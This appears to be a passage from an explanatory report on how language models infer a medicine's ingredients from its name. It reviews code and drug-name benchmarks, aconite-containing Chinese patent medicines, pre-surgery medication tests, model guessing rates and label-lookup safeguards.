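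Shen and colleagues found that misleading variable names had almost no effect when the answer was easy to read from the code. They asked three models what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where nearby lines settled the question. For example, a variable called "user_list" that holds the number 5 is still a number. Replacing the original name with a misleading one changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and accuracy fell for two of the models. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the test was mild because it changed only one name in each program.

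Together with the results on predicting outputs, this suggests that names override contents mainly when a model is saying what something is for, and much less when it is working out a specific detail. If the same holds for medicines, a misleading name would distort answers about a product's purpose more than answers about whether it contains liquorice. But code is very different from a list of herbs, so the pattern may not hold for medicines. The error rates may also not apply to the models of late 2026, because all four models that chose between descriptions date from 2024 or earlier.

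Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by showing the models examples with altered names, or by telling them that names might be wrong and having them substitute placeholders before summarising the code. Both methods helped, but the summaries were still worse than those for the original code. Training smaller models on code with placeholders made them rely less on names, so they also lost some of the benefit of accurate ones. For CodeT5, the overlap between its summaries and the reference summaries rose from 11.7 to 15.0 for code with borrowed names, but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 for code with the original names.

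Programmers rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues in code gave programmers a false first impression. The researchers did not give their own tests to people, so the results can't show whether models are easier to mislead than programmers.

### Names of newly approved drugs

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), which tests 13 models on medical questions in 15 languages, includes a test of unfamiliar drug names that seems at first to apply the same idea to medicines. The researchers collected the names of drugs approved in 2025, too late for the models to have learned about them. GPT-4 inserted the names into passages based on MedlinePlus, a US government health website, and the researchers generated questions whose answers appear word for word in the passages.

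Ghosh and colleagues told the models to refuse if they did not know the drug, and counted a reply as a success only if it stated outright that the model did not know the answer. Their paper mentions giving the models the questions and this instruction, but not the passages, so the models probably had to answer without them. If so, a failure means that the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The guess could have come from the ending of the drug's name, but also from the wording of the question or from general medical knowledge.

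The test can't detect override, whether or not the models saw the passages. If they did see them, the scoring would also be hard to defend, because it would count a correct answer copied from the passage as a failure.

In the eight languages that CLINIC classes as having the most text and data, the three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered that they did not know in roughly 90% to 95% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 69%, and three specialised medical models in only 29% to 39%. This fits the earlier finding that medical training made a model more likely to accept invented drugs.

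The names can't explain all of the variation. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave "I don't know" answers 93% of the time in English, 100% in French and 55% in Japanese, although the researchers derived the French and Japanese questions from the English ones. A model that gave this answer to every question would also get a perfect score. Asking similar questions about familiar drugs, with the same permission to refuse, would show whether a model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't.

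To test whether a name overrides the text, the researchers would have to show the models the passages and choose names that contradict them. For example, a passage could state that dimicillin lowers blood pressure and has no effect on bacteria. If a model answered that dimicillin treats infections, but gave the right use when the passage called the drug "Product A", it would have relied on the ending *-cillin* rather than the passage.

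## Consequences for medical advice, and safeguards

Patients usually ask whether they can take a double dose of a medicine or combine it with something else, rather than what it contains, but the answer depends on the ingredients. If a model infers the ingredients from the name and gets them wrong, the error can affect its advice without the user ever seeing an ingredient list.

Sanqi Shangyao Capsules show how this could happen. Their name means "sanqi injury medicine", which correctly identifies one ingredient and the use. But two of the other seven ingredients that Li and colleagues list, steamed caowu and xueshangyizhihao, are aconites (monkshood), which are poisonous plants. Xueshangyizhihao means roughly "a sprig of wormwood on the snow", so even someone who read that ingredient's name literally would not learn that it is poisonous.

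### What the name leaves out

Other sources confirm that the product contains aconite, though not all are complete. *An optimized high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) method for benzoylmesaconine determination*, a 2008 laboratory study, includes the capsules among products made with processed aconite root. *Progress in ICP-MS Analysis of Minerals and Heavy Metals in Traditional Medicine* lists xueshangyizhihao but not caowu among the ingredients of the tablets of the same name.

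Aconites contain aconitine and related alkaloids, which disturb the heart and nerves. According to *Combined blood purification and antiarrhythmic therapy for acute aconitine poisoning*, 0.2 mg of aconitine by mouth can poison a person, and more than 2 to 4 mg may be fatal. *When the cure turns toxic*, a case report, warns that xueshangyizhihao can cause fatal heart poisoning, for which there is no antidote. In *The Safe Use of Chinese Medicines Containing Aconitum Alkaloids*, Hong Kong's Chinese Medicine Regulatory Office says numbness of the mouth and limbs is an early symptom. It tells pregnant women not to use aconite medicines, and other patients to keep strictly to the dose.

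*Influence of Different Dosage Forms on Pharmacokinetics of 6 Alkaloids* explains that boiling or steaming caowu turns its most toxic alkaloids into weaker ones. The capsules also have an official recipe in the *Chinese Pharmacopoeia*, and nothing here implies that they are dangerous when patients take them as directed. But the dose matters more than people would expect from the name.

### From a wrong ingredient to wrong advice

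Suppose someone with a sprained wrist asks a chatbot three questions about the capsules, including one about Xiaohuoluo Pills, a remedy for joint pain. *Analysis of Chinese patent medicines containing toxic Chinese medicine decoction pieces* (Wang, 2025) lists the pills among products with two processed aconites, one of them caowu. The table compares advice based on a literal reading with advice based on the true ingredients.

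| Question | If the capsules contained only sanqi | With the true ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| It still hurts. Can I take a double dose? | Better not, but there is no great danger | No, because a little too much aconite can poison you |
| Can I take Xiaohuoluo Pills as well? | The two products have no poison in common | No, because both contain caowu and the amounts add up |
| My lips have gone numb. Can I wait until tomorrow? | The capsules are an unlikely cause | Stop taking them and get emergency help |

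The answers in the middle column follow sensibly from a wrong list, so someone who checked only the model's reasoning would find no fault in them.

Li and colleagues did not ask about safety, so these answers are invented. The two ingredient lists they recorded for the capsules were not literal readings of the name, but they would have led to very different advice. LLaMA3-Chinese-8B-Instruct listed astragalus and rehmannia. Neither is an aconite, so this list would be as falsely reassuring as one naming only sanqi.

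BianCang listed seventeen ingredients, twelve of them wrong. The list correctly included caowu, an aconite, and wrongly included nux vomica, the source of strychnine. A model reasoning from that list would warn against a double dose, though partly for the wrong reason. The longer list of errors would therefore have produced the safer answer to that question. A count of wrong ingredients is a poor guide to harm, because missing an aconite matters far more than missing the elder.

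A model might also give the right warning without recalling the ingredients, either because it has learned the warning directly or because it tells everyone to keep to the labelled dose. How often errors about ingredients lead to wrong advice therefore has to be measured, and no such test seems to exist for Chinese medicines. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development*, describe three kinds of error particular to this field: confusing terms, breaking the rules on which herbs must not be combined, and mixing up syndromes. They report that all three lack benchmarks.

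A question about Sanqi Shangyao Capsules could easily involve the second kind. *曾於香港引致不良反應的中藥材* (2004), a Hong Kong Department of Health reference document on herbs that have caused adverse reactions, advises against combining chuanwu, a closely related aconite, with fritillary bulb, a common cough remedy. A model may have learned this rule and still not apply it if it has not also learned that the capsules contain aconite.

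### Stopping medicines before surgery

The closest measurement comes from Japanese hospital pharmacy. Before an operation, a pharmacist reviews everything the patient takes and decides what to stop, for example because it thins the blood. This requires working out what each product contains.

Makieda, Ida and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, gave this task to nine models available in April 2025. They wrote 15 mock prescription sets with 105 items in all. Five hospital pharmacists judged whether each answer identified the drug, gave suitable times for stopping and restarting it, and justified those times correctly. An answer counted as correct if at least four of the five agreed.

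OpenAI's o3 scored 87.6% (92 of the 105 items), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp with 84.8% and GPT-4o with 83.8%. First and third place are only four items apart, so the ranking could easily change with another set of prescriptions. The lightweight models did worse, particularly on over-the-counter products, food supplements and drugs that combine several active ingredients.

It is often hard to tell what these products contain from their names. A combination drug may have several active ingredients under one brand name, and supplements are often named for an advertised effect. The pattern is what one would expect if small models had trouble identifying the ingredients from the name.

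Another possible explanation is that the lightweight models learned less about these products under any name. Makieda and colleagues also point out that standard guidance on stopping over-the-counter drugs and supplements is scarce, so a model could identify a supplement correctly and still be wrong about when to stop it. The overall score doesn't distinguish these failures. Scoring drug identification separately would help, as would a second run with the ingredients printed beside each name. If the lightweight models caught up in the second run, they hadn't known what the products contained.

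### Is there any documented harm?

There are no known cases of a patient being harmed because a model misread a medicine's name. This is only weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who treats someone for poisoning may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and the patient may not know that the chatbot misread the name.

The closest published case concerns the imprint on a pill. In *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), the journalist Jennifer Bresnick describes getting round white tablets labeled as citalopram 40 mg, an antidepressant, when she expected brown oblong ones. ChatGPT identified the tablets from a photo as ibuprofen 800 mg. When she mentioned that Google's AI summary had answered citalopram, ChatGPT replied that Google was wrong. Claude suggested atenolol, a heart drug, and then a smaller dose of ibuprofen.

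All the chatbots had told Bresnick to ask a pharmacist. Her pharmacist compared the tablets with the bottle they came from and found that they were citalopram. Bresnick had missed one dose. This is a single anecdote, but the mistake resembles filling a gap from a name. ChatGPT treated a cue that often identifies a drug as if it were conclusive, when the answer was in a database it had not checked.

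Aconite poisoning is well documented in cases that don't involve chatbots. *Unveiling Hidden Aconitum Alkaloids in a Poisoning-Implicated Tincture* cites 380 outbreaks in China between 2010 and 2020, with 1,889 cases and 75 deaths. In August 2026, Hong Kong's Department of Health reported in *提防中药中毒* on a patient who had taken a powder from a friend that came with no list of ingredients. The patient had chest pain and an irregular heartbeat and lost consciousness, and a urine test found aconite alkaloids. These cases show how dangerous it can be for people not to know what they are taking, but they don't show how often a model's advice would lead to such harm.

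### How readily models guess

Gap-filling can mislead a user only if the model gives its guess as an answer. Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess this way. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. It reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

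The percentages cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Out of every 100 such questions, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 59 wrongly and declined to answer 41, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 4 wrongly. A model that guesses often may still make fewer mistakes overall if it has learned more facts.

The test asks about facts in general, and a wrong guess can have many causes, so it does not measure reliance on names. It is relevant here because a model that hasn't learned what Sanqi Shangyao Capsules contain has little besides the name to guess from. If Gemini 4 Argon declined to guess about medicines as often as it did in this test, it would seldom present a literal reading of a name as fact. This is untested, and the behavior may not carry over to other languages. In the CLINIC test of newly approved drugs, Gemini 1.5 Flash admitted ignorance far less often in Japanese than in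 English.

### Looking up the name first

The obvious remedy for gap-filling is to look up the product before the model answers. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes AskFDALabel, a system that researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built to study drug safety. The system uses the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 to pick out the drug's name from the user's question. An ordinary database search then finds the official label, and the model answers from the label's text.

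In a test of the first step, the system recognised 2,037 of 2,141 trade names (95%). It searched for 1,848 of them exactly as written and replaced the other 189 with a similar or generic name. For example, it replaced both Atelvia and Actonel with risedronate sodium, their active ingredient, which Wu, Fang and colleagues counted as correct.

Copying a drug's brand name into a search box is safer than replacing it with the generic name, because copying requires no knowledge of the drug. To replace Atelvia with risedronate, a model has to remember what Atelvia is, and the purpose of the lookup was to avoid relying on the model's memory. The generic name also doesn't show which product the patient takes. Atelvia and Actonel both contain risedronate, but patients take Atelvia after breakfast and Actonel before it, so one product's label gives the wrong instructions for the other.

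Once AskFDALabel has the right label, it seems to miss few dangers. Of 211 drugs that experts had already classified by their risk to the liver, it flagged 153 of the 154 risky ones. It also flagged 13 of the 57 that the experts had considered free of risk, but seven of those 13 labels did contain terms for liver injury, in four cases because the label had changed since the experts' classification.

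The lookup has gaps, however. The name test covered only US prescription drugs that generic makers use as a reference, so it excluded supplements and Chinese patent medicines. The liver test left out 76 further drugs because their makers had withdrawn or discontinued them and the database no longer offered their labels. People may still have such drugs at home. The search in that test also favored labels for single-ingredient products, which makes sense for studying one substance, but a patient who asks about a combination drug could get the label for only part of it.

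A lookup for Chinese medicines would need the dosage form as well as the name, because Huoxue Tongmai Tablets and Capsules, for example, have different ingredients. It would also need complete records. A system that relied on the review's ingredient list for Sanqi Shangyao tablets would miss the caowu. One that checked ingredients against Wang's list of 68 toxic materials would miss the xueshangyizhihao, because Wang counted only materials the pharmacopoeia marks as toxic.

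It also matters what the system does when it finds nothing. For the invented drug dimicillin, an empty result is correct, and a system that stopped there could not make up a dose. A system that accepted the nearest match might return the label for ampicillin, and one that fell back on the model's memory would again be guessing from the name's ending. Even with retrieval, Li and colleagues' system was correct only 82% of the time.

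### Quoting the label or the package

A model can also quote the label directly, which lets a simple program check the quotation word for word. The quotation can provide much more information than the name. Dieda Wanhua Oil, roughly "ten thousand flowers oil for falls and blows", is a Chinese remedy for bruises and sprains. A line near the top of its template leaflet, one of 32 in gov.cn's *公告〔2017〕175号附件* (2018), names two poisonous ingredients, nux vomica and raw arisaema, that nobody could infer from the product's name.

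Even an exact quotation omits whatever the leaflet omits, though. When China's National Medical Products Administration (2022) explained why it was drafting new rules for leaflets, it noted that those of some older Chinese medicines lack safety information. Under side effects or contraindications, they often say only "not yet clear", which a reader could easily take to mean that there are none. Wang adds that leaflets generally omit the amounts of toxic ingredients, so someone taking two products with the same toxic ingredient can't work out the total dose. Of the 1,336 patent medicines that Chinese health insurance covers, 470 contain at least one toxic material.

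If the model has no database, it can ask the user to type in the ingredients from the package or send a photo. The model then doesn't have to infer the contents from the name, and this works even for products that no database covers. For Sanqi Shangyao Capsules, a full ingredient list would include both aconites, so any model that recognises them could identify them.

A product's ingredient list isn't always complete, and some products, like the friend's powder in Hong Kong, have no list. Under *中成藥說明書指引* (2024), Hong Kong's guidance on leaflets, a product with three or more active ingredients has to name only more than half of them, or at least five out of eight. By this rule alone, a leaflet for Sanqi Shangyao Capsules could omit both aconites, although it would still have to mention any toxic effects. A model should therefore ask whether the list is complete and should not assume that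 an unlisted ingredient is absent.

Neither method prevents a misleading name from overriding the listed contents. The experiments with computer code showed that such a name can distort a model's description of contents it can see, and nobody has run the equivalent test with medicines. One precaution would be to give the model the ingredient list under a neutral name such as "Product A", have it work out the risks, and restore the real name only in the reply. This is also untested, and if the list were incomplete, the model would lose useful information that the real name provides.

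### Admitting ignorance, and asking a pharmacist

When a model has neither learned a product's ingredients nor received them, its answer should state this. The answer can still discuss what the name suggests. For Sanqi Shangyao Capsules, a good answer would explain that the name indicates sanqi and a use for injuries, that injury medicines can also contain poisonous herbs, and that the user should not take extra capsules before checking the full ingredient list.

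Instructions can make models more cautious, as the one-line warning about invented medical terms did, but a more cautious model may also reject some real drugs. A patient who gets no answer about a real medicine may turn to a less reliable source. Having models admit ignorance also doesn't prevent confident errors, such as HuatuoGPT2-7B's claim that Xinnaojian Tablets contain no tea.

Makieda and colleagues conclude that a pharmacist should make the final check, since even the best models in their study were wrong on 10% to 20% of items. The study can't show how much this check would help, because it used the pharmacists' own judgment as the standard of correctness. Pharmacists can also be wrong, and three licensed practitioners did worse than a small Qwen model on the exam questions in TCMQA. Pharmacists' main advantage is access to better evidence. For example, Bresnick's pharmacist could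 fetch the bottle instead of relying on her memory of what an imprint meant.

This safeguard fails if the patient acts on the chatbot's answer without visiting the pharmacy. It is also weaker if the pharmacist sees only the model's conclusion. A model's explanation seldom shows that the answer is based on the ending of the drug's name, so it may sound well informed even when the answer is a guess. A reply would be much easier to check if it included the exact product name, the dosage form and the ingredient list behind the advice. The pharmacist could then compare the list with the box and notice that the aconites were missing.
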